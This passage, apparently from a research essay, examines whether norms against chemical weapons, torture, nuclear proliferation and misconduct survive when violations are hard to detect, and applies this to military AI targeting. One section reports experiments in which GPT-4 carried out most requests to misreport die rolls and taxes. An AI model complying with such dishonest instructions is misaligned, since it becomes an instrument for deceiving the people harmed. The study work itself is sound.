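The samples that refugees had collected were bee faeces. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, found under a microscope that one sample was mainly pollen. Laboratories in several countries examined at least 100 samples and found the same in every one. US officials suggested that the attackers had added pollen to carry the toxin into people's lungs. But the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia, its mixture differed even between spots on the same leaf, and tests on one sample showed that the grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. In March 1984 Meselson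 and two bee specialists in Thailand saw wild honeybees, flying almost too high to notice, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more.

The toxin findings came almost entirely from one laboratory at the University of Minnesota. It had previously handled large amounts of the same toxins, so traces could have contaminated the samples. Its highest reading was 143 parts per million, but neither the US Army's laboratory nor Porton Down could confirm that result in its own portion of the sample. The Army laboratory found no trichothecenes in 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks. Many refugees described rocket attacks, but nobody recovered a chemical munition.

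The early interviews were unreliable too. US Army interviewers used leading questions, and their interpreters chose only refugees who said they had witnessed attacks. From November 1983 a joint team from the State and Defense departments worked more carefully, interviewing people again and comparing their accounts with those of others who had been nearby. One man who had claimed to have seen attacks "with his own eyes" now said he had only heard about them. The team looked into 36 suspected attacks between December 1983 and June 1984 and found no medical confirmation of any. The US government never publicly acknowledged the team's negative conclusions, which came out through freedom-of-information requests.

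Katz and Singer, in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (2007), reached a very different view after studying 8,529 pages of declassified documents. They sorted the evidence into 12 blocks, ranked each for reliability and scored it against competing explanations. They concluded that the evidence strongly, but not definitively, supports the use of some chemical or biological weapon. Refugees' reports from 1979 to 1982 matched other intelligence, such as known battles and flight paths, more than 60% of the time. People in Afghanistan, where nobody has observed such bee showers, described similar symptoms. Some samples that tested positive for toxin contained no pollen. Katz and Singer also trust the early interviews more than the later ones, because by 1983 refugees knew they might benefit from claiming to be victims.

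The two accounts conflict even over who was tested. Katz and Singer report results for 146 alleged victims, 26 of them positive, and say that every control sample was negative. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 military intelligence report on 146 people identified as controls, 24 of whom tested positive. If their account is right, the positive results are not evidence of an attack.

The case against the accusation is much stronger. A match between refugees' stories and known battles doesn't show that poison was used, because battles also bring smoke, blast injuries and disease. Katz and Singer acknowledge that their reliability rankings rest on their own judgement. Someone may still have used a chemical weapon in one of these wars, but the evidence that the United States presented did not show it.

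The Soviet Union denied the US accusation that it had violated the ban on toxin weapons, and suffered little harm from it. The accusation probably hurt the United States more. A 1984 press report, *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces*, described a serious erosion of the US government's scientific credibility. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) noted that the administration was still repeating the charge in its 1987 report to Congress on Soviet violations. The ban survived, but future violators can cite the discredited accusation as a precedent.

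US officials were right to suspect the Soviet Union of cheating on biological weapons, and this may have made them too ready to believe the false allegation that "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia was a Soviet-supplied toxin weapon. Governments that distrust a rival's use of AI could easily make the same mistake, and they would have no physical evidence like the pollen in the yellow rain samples, which indicated that the substance was bee droppings.

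### Syria's chemical attacks

In Syria, investigators established that chemical attacks had taken place and who was responsible. The country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tons of chemicals. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017* notes that the attacks nevertheless continued irregularly.

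A joint body of the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) was at first responsible for identifying the perpetrators. Russia, Syria's ally, ended that body's work with a veto. According to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*, two-thirds of the OPCW's member states then voted to create their own investigation team.

The team's findings were specific. Its first report, as quoted by Al-Bab (2020), states that at about 6:00 on 30 March 2017 an Su-22 aircraft of the Syrian air force's 50th Brigade left Shayrat airbase and dropped a sarin bomb on the village of Ltamenah, affecting at least 60 people. The third report covered the 2018 attack on Douma. According to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*, the team found that a helicopter from Dumayr airbase had dropped two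 cylinders of chlorine on residential buildings, killing 43 civilians.

The order of events shows whether blame stopped the attacks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | The joint body blames Syrian forces for chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 |
| March 2017 | Three sarin and chlorine attacks on Ltamenah |
| April 2017 | Sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun; US missiles hit Shayrat airbase |
| October 2017 | The joint body blames Syria for Khan Shaykhun |
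| February 2018 | Chlorine attack on Saraqib |
| April 2018 | Chlorine attack on Douma; the United States, Britain and France launch missile strikes |
| April 2020 | The OPCW team blames the Syrian air force for Ltamenah |
| January 2023 | The OPCW team blames the Syrian air force for Douma |

Syrian forces carried out at least six more chemical attacks after investigators first named them as responsible. Reports of new attacks became rare after the middle of 2018, but it is hard to credit the investigators for this. The OPCW team had not yet published anything, the Western missile strikes came at the same time, and the government was winning the war and had fewer besieged towns left to attack.

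The Syrian government faced missile strikes and sanctions, and in 2021 the OPCW's members suspended its voting rights. But the OPCW team is not a court, and Prothom Alo's *‘Syrian air force used chemical weapons in 2017 attacks’* reports that the team removed the names of individual suspects from its first report and left any further action to governments. Russia had already blocked attempts to refer Syria to the International Criminal Court, according to Rudaw. In May 2023, four months after the Douma report, the Arab League readmitted Syria. The government fell to rebels in December 2024 for reasons that had little to do with chemical weapons.

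In terms of the detection threshold, the chance of correct attribution was high, but exposure took away too little of what the Syrian government valued. The norm held up better than compliance with it. Syria and Russia denied that Syria had used chemical weapons and never defended their use, while other states gave the OPCW a new power to assign blame. Better evidence about AI in targeting could have the same mixed result if a powerful ally protects the violator.

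### Torture that leaves no marks

Scrutiny can also change how people break a norm. In *Torture and Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Darius Rejali traced the history of "clean" torture, methods such as sleep deprivation, forced standing, near-drowning and electric shocks that cause severe suffering but leave few lasting marks. Police and soldiers from Britain, France and the United States were early users of many of them. Rejali argues that public monitoring led to their use, because journalists, courts and voters could hold officials to account for a prisoner's scars, while officials could deny a story told without them. When human rights organisations began to monitor more of the world in the 1960s and 1970s, authoritarian governments that cared about their image adopted the same methods.

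In 1971, British security forces in Northern Ireland subjected 14 detainees to hooding, loud noise, forced standing against a wall, and deprivation of sleep, food and drink. Newspapers published the detainees' accounts within about two months, and in 1972 the prime minister, Edward Heath, banned the techniques. Ireland took Britain to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 1978 that the treatment was inhuman and degrading but did not amount to torture, so Britain avoided the most damaging label. Despite the ban, British soldiers in Iraq hooded prisoners and forced them into stress positions in 2003.

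There are good objections to Rejali's argument. Clean torture is hard to discover, so democracies could appear to favour it simply because their journalists and courts look harder. The historian Alfred McCoy argues instead that psychological research funded by the CIA in the 1950s produced many of the modern techniques and that US training spread them abroad. Rejali replies that most of the methods are older than this research and that torturers learned them from one another, as craftsmen do. This reply addresses McCoy's explanation better than it addresses the difference in scrutiny.

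Even if Rejali is right, monitoring may still do some good. The total amount of torture could have fallen even as the mix of methods changed, and the historical record is too poor to show whether it did.

An army that fears criticism of autonomous weapons can similarly avoid it by keeping an officer at the console to approve each target without really checking it. A rule that requires only the officer's presence would encourage this.

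### Which technologies states have managed to control

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why states have reached arms control agreements on some technologies and not others. They start from the dilemma that an agreement needs enough monitoring to catch cheats, but inspectors may also learn military or commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement.

Two features of a technology determine how bad the dilemma is. The first is distinguishability, which Vaynman and Volpe define as how easily others can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on how similar the two are in appearance, development and deployment, and on how fast someone could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, states need more intrusive monitoring. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspectors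 checking one weapon may see much else, so states are reluctant to let them in.

Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies on both features. Some changed over time, which produced 29 episodes in all.

| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Agreements with various kinds of monitoring (long-range missiles since 1970) | Sometimes agreements with intrusive inspections (nuclear and chemical technology) |
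| Many uses | Agreements that rely on spying or limited inspections (warships, aircraft) | The "dead zone", with almost no agreements (cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953) |

The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly ran a large biological weapons programme, which suggests that without verification a state could hide even a major violation.

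Vaynman and Volpe's most persuasive evidence comes from technologies that moved between categories. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their numbers of long-range missiles. The Soviet Union launched satellites and warheads on the same boosters from the same sites, so the United States demanded inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and used well-known launch sites. Because US intelligence could now tell them apart, the United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Spy satellites had also improved, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that in a 1971 estimate US intelligence attributed the change to differences in the rockets themselves.

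In space, by contrast, advances in technology made violations harder to identify. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit, needed no inspections because US intelligence was confident it could recognise an orbiting bomb. In the 1970s spacecraft became more versatile, and one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the US Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it was not one. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that compliance with a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that the information disclosed by inspections could "create an unacceptable risk".

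Civilian and military nuclear programs are hard to tell apart, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors who visit a reactor learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this is why many states accepted international inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Any signs of military use would be in the software, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. States would refuse this access because the same algorithms might reveal how other weapons or commercial products work. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI "will face insurmountable challenges", even after states understand its effects better.

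That forecast goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The dead zone contains only five episodes, and governments probably never had much reason to ban motor vehicles. Vaynman and Volpe also left out technologies that only improve other weapons, partly because states gain little from mutual restraint over them. AI in targeting is largely such a technology, so placing it in the dead zone is an extrapolation. States also agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention without being able to verify compliance, and the same could happen with the planned instrument on autonomous weapons.

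Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour whose effects others can see, rather than possession of a technology. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this by banning the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their manufacture. But under such a rule, others can respond only after the damage is done. Vaynman and Volpe's advice favours norms on conduct and is of little use for norms on method.

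### When exposing a violation weakens the norm

Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that a norm's defenders sometimes have good reason to keep a violation secret, because publicity can weaken the norm. It can reveal that violations are more common than people thought, which suggests that violators suffer little disgrace. It can also alert a violator's rivals to a threat, and they may then break the rule to protect themselves.

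The formal model has an enforcer, a violator and a third state. Suppose, for illustration, that building nuclear weapons is worth 3 to the third state, plus another 4 if its neighbour has them, but that it would lose 5 by weakening the rule. It abstains if it knows the neighbour has none, since 3 is less than 5, and builds if it knows the neighbour has them, since 7 is more than 5. If it is unsure, it builds only when it thinks the neighbour is more than 50% likely to have them. An enforcer can therefore preserve restraint by keeping the third state unsure whether its neighbour has nuclear weapons.

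The enforcer should conceal a violation when it can't make the violator stop and others would probably follow the violator's example. Otherwise it should publish what it knows. Carnegie and Carson tested this on 13 secret nuclear programmes that the United States had discovered, using declassified intelligence reports and policy memos.

| | Violator likely to give in | Violator unlikely to give in |
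|---|---|---|
| Low risk that others follow | Publicised: Algeria, Libya | Publicised: Argentina, Brazil |
| High risk that others follow | Publicised: Iraq after 1990, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan | Concealed: India, Iraq before 1990, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa |

Israel is the clearest example. By 1969 US officials believed that it had a nuclear weapon and that nothing would persuade it to give the weapon up. They feared that Arab states would seek Soviet nuclear protection or eventually their own bombs, and that countries elsewhere would lose interest in the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Nixon appears to have promised not to press Israel as long as it neither tested nor announced a weapon.

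The United States treated South Korea differently because it had more influence there. After finding in 1975 that South Korea was seeking a nuclear weapon, the United States warned potential suppliers of nuclear equipment, let officials leak the story to newspapers and threatened to cut military aid. South Korea suspended its formal programme in December 1976.

These documents are strong evidence of what US officials believed. A 1975 CIA study argued that if new nuclear states kept their status ambiguous, others would be reacting to a suspicion rather than a certainty. Carnegie and Carson also consider whether the United States was simply protecting its allies. They answer that it concealed the programmes of India and Iraq, which were not allies, but they accept that Pakistan's case has more than one explanation.

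It is less clear that the officials were right. Nobody can know what would have happened if Washington had announced Israel's bomb in 1969. The closest test came in July 1970, when *The New York Times* reported that US officials assumed Israel had a bomb or the parts for one. The paper added that officials were especially worried about the effect on India, Japan and Sweden. India tested a device in 1974, but it had its own reasons, above all China. Japan joined the treaty in 1976, and Sweden stayed in it. This is weak evidence, because the article was not official confirmation, but it does not suggest that the norm was about to collapse.

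The model assumes that a state's willingness to comply does not depend on how many others comply, so it accounts for the fear of a dangerous neighbour but not the discouraging effect of widespread cheating. Evidence for that effect comes only from the documents and from research on other subjects, such as tax evasion. The model also assumes that an enforcer can't publicise a violation that never happened, but the yellow rain affair shows that an enforcer can do this.

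Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that concealment also has a drawback. Once states know that the enforcer hides some violations, its silence no longer reassures them, and they may arm against programmes that don't exist. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced, and governments then gave the International Atomic Energy Agency stronger powers. Carnegie and Carson think fear of further hidden violations may have been part of the reason.

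Both dangers apply to AI. If faster targeting wins battles, an army that learns its rival has removed humans from the decision will want to do the same. A report that a dozen armies approve targets in seconds might convince the others that nobody takes the norm seriously. A government that discovers such practices therefore has a reason to stay silent even when no ally is involved. But the nuclear cases depended on an enforcer that supported the norm and knew more than everyone else. For AI in warfare, the states with the best intelligence are also among its heaviest users, so their silence may protect them more than it protects the norm.

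### Violations missing from the record

Historians can only study violations that somebody discovered. If secret violations each had a 5% chance per year of coming to light, just over half would still be secret after 13 years. Those that have come to light are likely to be the ones that left bodies, involved many people or were committed by governments that later fell, so the known cases make detection look easier than it is.

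Some of a norm's successes are also hard to observe. A government that considered a secret programme and dropped it for fear of exposure may leave no record, or only a memo that stays classified for decades. The known cases therefore can't show how often violations escape notice or how often the fear of exposure prevents them.

These cases can still disprove general claims. The Soviet programme shows that a large violation can stay hidden for many years without destroying the norm against it, and Syria shows that correct attribution does not always stop a violator. Vaynman and Volpe's findings are less affected by the problem, because treaties and failed negotiations usually leave records whether or not anyone cheats. But a treaty's existence is weak evidence of whether its members obey it.

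The record of violations is probably even less complete for AI, because armies control most of the evidence of how they chose their targets. Experiments partly avoid this problem, because researchers who set up the opportunities to cheat can count violations that nobody else notices.

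## Experiments and field studies on detection, deniability and shaming

Experimenters know who broke the rules even when no participant does, and they can vary how much participants see while holding everything else constant. Most participants are students or online volunteers playing for small sums, so the results are better evidence of which way people respond to uncertainty than of how strongly a defence ministry would respond. Field studies of companies and taxpayers involve higher stakes but give researchers less control.

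### Punishing on uncertain evidence

In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni had 192 people in Bonn, mostly students, play a public-goods game in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributions benefited the group at the contributor's expense.

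After contributing, players saw a figure for what each of the others had given. In most groups, they could then pay one token to take three from another player. In some groups the figures were always right, and in others 10% or 50% of them were random numbers. All players knew the error rate. The last row of the table comes from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory.

| Accuracy of the figures | Could players punish? | How often they punished | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share of the possible gain achieved in rounds 6–10 |
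|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 13% of opportunities | 16.8 | 69% |
| 90% | Yes | 18% | 16.4 | 44% |
| 50% | Yes | 25% | 11.3 | 8% |
| 50% | No | – | 8.8 | 34% |
| 100% | No | – | 9.2 | 37% |

In an experiment by Grechenig and colleagues, players punished about twice as often when half the figures were wrong as when all were right, though a little more mildly each time. The researchers had expected players to punish less when they might punish the wrong person. Many of those punished had given generously, and they tended to give less in the next round. With half the figures wrong, contributions were not clearly higher than in groups that could not punish at all, and punishment used up most of the group's gains. At 90% accuracy people still cooperated, but they ended up no better off than players who could not punish.

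Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, studied false accusations without missed violations. In Sydney, 339 students played 50 rounds in groups of three, and in each round every player either kept 20 tokens or contributed them all. In half of the versions, the public record was accurate. In the others, it exposed every player who kept the tokens, but it also showed 10% of contributions as failures to contribute. Even if all three players always contributed, these errors would make at least one of them appear not to have contributed in 27% of rounds.

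| Punishment available | Contribution, accurate records | Net profit, accurate records | Contribution, 10% false records | Net profit, 10% false records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Regular (1 token takes 3) | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Strong (1 token takes 6) | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

In Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, harsher punishment raised players' earnings when records were accurate. When some records were false, players earned less with regular punishment than with none, although only one of the two statistical tests confirms this. Strong punishment raised contributions again, but players then earned about as much as those who could not punish. The cost of punishment did not fall as players gained experience, because honest players kept acquiring bad records and others kept punishing them.

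One remedy is to have groups, rather than individuals, decide on punishment. In *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, Ambrus and Greiner (2019) found that groups that punished by majority vote cooperated more and earned more than groups whose members punished one another individually, mainly because voting curbed the punishment of people who had contributed. Voting groups did better with both accurate and inaccurate records. This favours joint findings by an international body over accusations by single governments.

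Two other experiments studied the likelihood of punishment. Sousa (2010) found that the power to punish did not promote cooperation when punishment seldom took effect. Baumann and Friehe, in *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, studied a game in which some players could take money from others and an uninvolved player could punish the takers. Would-be takers responded strongly to the chance of punishment but not to its size. The uninvolved players took the quality of the evidence into account, unlike the players in Bonn, who were judging people in their own group.

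Unlike these players, who saw only a number on a screen, a government can investigate, demand an explanation and consult its allies before it acts. But it also has alliances to protect, which the players did not. Axelrod's norms game predicts that too few witnesses will punish, whereas the players in Bonn punished too readily. Governments probably make both mistakes, staying silent about friends and accusing rivals on thin evidence, as the United States did over yellow rain.

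### Excuses and wilful ignorance

A commander who never asks how a program picked its targets can later say truthfully that he did not know. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, by Kuang, Dana and Weber, tested a simple version of this excuse. "Moral wiggle room" is the freedom that uncertainty gives people to act selfishly and still think well of themselves. In the main experiment, as described in Spiekermann's *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (2013), one player chose between option A, which paid the chooser $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. When the chooser could see all the payoffs, 74% took the fair option, B.

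In another version, the choosers' own payoffs stayed the same, but there was an even chance that the stranger's were swapped, which would make A better for both. Choosers could find out for free by clicking a button. Spiekermann reports that 44% did not click, and 86% of those took A. According to *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game*, the share of selfish choices rose from 26% to 63%. Kuang and colleagues also found less generosity when the stranger could not tell what the chooser had done.

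Later experiments have replicated the result. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, found it in a double-blind design, which suggests that people wanted to protect their self-image, not only their standing with the experimenter. In *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, about two-thirds of American participants avoided the information, and selfish choices rose by about 21 percentage points. The rise was 32 points when the other person supported the same party, so the excuse had the most effect when participants would otherwise have treated the other person well.

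However, some people stay ignorant because they don't bother to look, rather than to serve their own interests. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* reports that 23% of participants stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, but so did 13% of those who had nothing to gain and faced no conflict between fairness and efficiency. An officer who approves targets without opening the supporting file may likewise be tired or hurried rather than looking for an excuse.

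Excuses also matter less where the norm is weak. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* notes that in some settings taking the largest bribe may not count as a serious violation, so people have less need for an excuse. If an army sees nothing wrong with letting software choose targets, its officers won't need to avoid finding out whether it does.

Another experiment that Spiekermann describes comes closer to testing whether people will deceive an outside observer. Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner recruited 701 members of the public through the website of the German newspaper *Die Welt*. Each player decided how much of either €1,000 or €3,000 to share with a stranger. Some players with €3,000 gave exactly €500, which would look like an even split to anyone who thought they had only €1,000. 2.6% did this when the stranger would learn the true sum, compared with 7.6% when the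 stranger would not.

### Cheating through an AI

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, brought machines into this kind of research with 13 experiments. In the first, 597 participants reported ten die rolls and earned one cent for a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others handed the job to a machine, in one of three ways:

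- Some wrote an explicit rule for each roll, such as "if it is a 2, report a 6". About 75% of them were honest.
- Some chose a set of example reports to train the machine, ranging from accurate to all sixes. About half chose the honest set.
- Some turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Only about 15% set it to full accuracy.

Among those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. A second experiment, with 801 participants, made delegation optional. About half delegated, and they showed nearly the same pattern.

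The difference between the 75% and the 15% is the most important result, because a machine did the reporting in both cases. Participants who turned the dial could get the machine to cheat without spelling out the lie. Köbis and colleagues mention a real rental-pricing program that was marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" and that US authorities accused of price-fixing. A headquarters gives a similar instruction when it asks its targeting software for more targets a day without saying how certain each one must be.

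When people had to put their request in words, they did not ask machines to cheat much more than they asked other people to. In the die-roll task, 390 participants wrote instructions for both human and AI agents, and Köbis and colleagues found no clear difference in how often they asked for cheating. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, participants wanted AI agents to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents 85.0%.

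Human agents carried out dishonest requests much less often than the AI model GPT-4 did. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a research summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that human agents carried out 42% of requests to cheat fully on the die rolls, although obeying would have earned them a bonus. GPT-4 carried out 93%. In the tax task, the figures were 26% for humans and 61% for GPT-4. General reminders about honesty reduced the machines' compliance somewhat, and an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the user's own message, worked best. All the models tested are now at least two generations old, and current ones may refuse more or less often. The human result will probably remain valid longer, because people often refuse dishonest orders, and replacing them with software removes that obstacle.

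Participants faced no penalty for cheating, so these experiments measure conscience rather than fear of exposure. In the formal model, a vague interface lowers the inner penalty for a violation, so the norm survives only if violations are more likely to be detected. Köbis and colleagues also note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. For example, a dial set to "maximize profit" is a record of intent, if an investigator can obtain it.

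The stakes were a few cents, and no one in the experiments had a legal adviser or a superior, so the results don't show that 85% of commanders would cheat if given a dial. But an army or company could easily apply the finding by requiring whoever sets the software's goal to write down what the software may and may not do to reach it.

### When publicity changes conduct

The best evidence that publicity deters companies comes from US workplace safety. The federal inspectorate, OSHA, sends a press release to local media when its penalty against a company exceeds a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. In *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020), the economist Matthew Johnson used this cutoff to estimate the added effect of publicity. He found that a press release led to 73% fewer violations at other companies within about three miles. For comparison, earlier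 research found that an ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the inspected site by 48%. Johnson calculated that one press release deters as many violations as 210 inspections.

Workplaces improved and injuries fell only in areas where unions were strong. Johnson thinks the most likely explanation is that bad publicity gives workers more leverage to make demands, and unions help them use it. Workers also see every day whether a machine is missing a guard, so an employer can hardly hide it from them.

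Engineers at some AI companies are a comparable group, because they can see how the company uses its models and could find work elsewhere. Armed forces have no equivalent of a union with the right to stop work over unsafe targeting. Johnson's result also depends on inspectors who can enter a workplace and document what they find. OSHA publicised violations it had already established, so the study supports publicising well-founded findings but not shaming on suspicion.

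Tax authorities have also tried publicity, and Van Erp's *Shaming and Compliance* reviews the research. After Norway put its citizens' tax records in a searchable online database in 2001, business owners reported 3% more income on average. In 2012 Slovenia announced that it would publish the names of businesses owing more than €5,000 in tax. These businesses cut their debts by 8.5% before the first list appeared, and those that sold to consumers cut theirs most. But 96% of the businesses on the first list were also on the second. Greece also publishes such lists but has seen no similar improvement, which scholars attribute to the public's low regard for paying tax.

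The Slovenian businesses responded to the threat of exposure, but once on the list they had little left to protect. Syrian forces continued their chemical attacks after investigators first named them. A warning with a deadline, followed by publication only if nothing changes, therefore looks better than immediate exposure. The consumer effect suggests that a company selling a chatbot to the public has more to fear from a scandal than a contractor whose only customer is a defence ministry. Van Erp adds that shaming works best in a community that agrees the conduct is wrong and whose opinion the offender values. Norms on military AI do not yet have such agreement.

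### What the public condemns

Exposure harms a violator's reputation only if the audience objects to the violation. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013) began a line of survey experiments in which many Americans have supported nuclear strikes described as more effective than conventional ones. Those who objected mainly feared setting a precedent that others might follow against the United States or its allies. On this view, the public judges results and gives little weight to a norm against a particular method.

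Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, reached a different conclusion with a design that separates the weapon from its effects. In January 2023 they showed 1,046 American adults ten pairs of possible US strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory. Each strike used a randomly chosen weapon, had a 65% or 95% chance of success, and would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. Respondents rated each strike on a five-point scale and picked one from each pair.

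| Change in the strike | Effect on approval (five-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Success 95% likely instead of 65% | +0.18 |
| "A massive amount of" deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |
| Cyber weapon instead of conventional | +0.06 (could be chance) |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical weapon instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological weapon instead of conventional | −0.76 |
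| Nuclear weapon instead of conventional | −0.91 |

Respondents said casualties influenced them more than the type of weapon did, but switching to a nuclear weapon reduced their approval more than raising the death toll from "some" to "a massive amount" did. When a nuclear strike was more likely to succeed than the alternative, 76% still chose the alternative. Fear of retaliation does not explain this, because respondents thought a counterattack was about equally likely after a conventional strike and a chemical one.

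Differences in the scenarios partly explain the disagreement with *Atomic Aversion*. The target in that study was an al-Qaeda affiliate, which could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, while Allison and colleagues chose two nuclear-armed states and offered several alternatives. Allison and colleagues used an online panel that was not fully representative, and all their respondents considered the same kind of war. Their newer study is still better evidence on norms about method, because it held deaths and effectiveness constant.

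This is encouraging for campaigners against autonomous weapons, because it shows that people can object to how a strike kills as well as to how many it kills. But respondents knew which weapon each strike used, whereas the role of software in a real strike may stay hidden. The public also showed no aversion to cyber weapons, which some scholars regard as "bloodless". Allison and colleagues say that AI targeting has not yet faced a campaign and backlash like those that stigmatised nuclear and chemical weapons. If people come to see AI targeting as precise and clean, they may show no aversion to it either.

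### How well denials work

Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, tested which responses help a government accused of wrongdoing. About 2,800 Americans read about an unnamed foreign country that had allegedly invaded a neighbour or imprisoned its opponents. Depending on the version, the accused government declined to comment, denied the facts, argued that the law was out of date, or admitted the act but said an emergency justified it. Some respondents then read a rebuttal from a United Nations expert body.

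The denial made respondents less certain of the government's guilt and lowered their willingness to punish it by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The appeal to an emergency had an effect almost twice as large. It made respondents less outraged but did not make them doubt the facts. Attacking the law had no clear effect on support for punishment.

The UN's rebuttal fully cancelled out the denial but only partly offset the appeal to an emergency. Reminding respondents that critics had accused the UN of bias made no significant difference. Morse and Pratt repeated the survey with 285 officials, mostly from foreign and defence ministries, and found a similar pattern. They recruited these officials through LinkedIn. Only 2% of those they contacted took part, and more than half of the participants were American, so the sample is a rough guide to what officials think.

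A government accused of handing its targeting to software could use either reply. It could deny the charge by saying that an officer approved every strike, or appeal to an emergency by saying that it had seconds to stop an attack. In the experiment, the UN body rebutted the denial of an invasion by citing physical evidence and eyewitnesses. To rebut a denial about the AI's role in a strike, it would need logs or testimony from inside the headquarters. Without that evidence, the denial would keep its full effect. The appeal to an emergency would probably win some sympathy even if the evidence came out.

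The survey measured attitudes to an invented country a few minutes after people read about it. Real audiences already have opinions about the accused, and a modest shift in public support for sanctions may never influence the officials who decide on them. Morse and Pratt's findings are more useful for comparing replies to an accusation than for predicting the consequences a violator would face.

### Blaming the software

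A government that cannot deny a mistaken strike may blame the machine. Morse and Pratt recall that after Iran's armed forces shot down an airliner in January 2020, officials first cited a mechanical fault, then admitted "human error" but blamed the United States for the crisis in which it happened. If AI had helped make the decision to strike, a government could also cite "software error".

Blaming the software may not persuade many people. In a 2015 survey experiment on autonomous weapons, James Igoe Walsh found that respondents still held political and military leaders responsible when such weapons were used, and also assigned responsibility to designers and programmers. Allison and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Traven and others, in which Americans tended to believe that heavy civilian casualties were intentional. A leader who blames the software would have to overcome that suspicion.

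Decision-support systems are a harder case than fully autonomous weapons because an officer has formally approved each target, so leaders can blame the officer as well as the software. The public might still hold the leaders responsible for the deaths but never learn whether they broke a norm on how to choose targets.

### Where the designs agree and clash

Johnson's study suggests that publicity achieves a lot with little effort, while the public-goods experiments suggest that punishment can do more harm than good. Most of this difference comes from the quality of the evidence of violations. An OSHA press release follows an inspection and a fine, so it resembles the games in which players had accurate records and punished people who had really cheated. If the only evidence that an army let software choose its targets is an unusually fast run of strikes, accusing it is closer to the Bonn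 game in which half the figures were wrong.

The experiments produced conflicting results on the severity of penalties. Baumann and Friehe found that the size of the penalty had no deterrent effect, but in Ambrus and Greiner's game, doubling the penalty's force raised contributions from 9.6 to 16.0. Cheating in that game always left a bad record, so the harsher penalty could take effect. Harsher sanctions are likely to achieve less than hoped where the AI's role rarely comes to light, as Sousa's result on rare enforcement also suggests.

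The studies disagree most about how doubt affects the people who judge. Players in Bonn punished more often as their information got worse, while Morse and Pratt's respondents wanted less punishment once a denial had made them unsure. The players could not hear from the accused, and they had lost money themselves. Governments may behave like the players when judging a rival, and more like the survey respondents when judging a distant country or an ally. If so, uncertainty about AI would lead governments to accuse rivals too often and allies too rarely.

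The studies of excuses agree more closely. People behave worse when they can avoid knowing the consequences, give a vague instruction or pass off a large sum as a small one. But in all of these experiments, the hidden fact was either what someone had done or how their action would affect others. A direct test of a norm on AI use would show observers a military strike, its victims and the attacker, and hide only whether a person or a program had chosen the target. Recent wars have produced many such cases, but without a comparison group.

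## How AI's role in military targeting came to light

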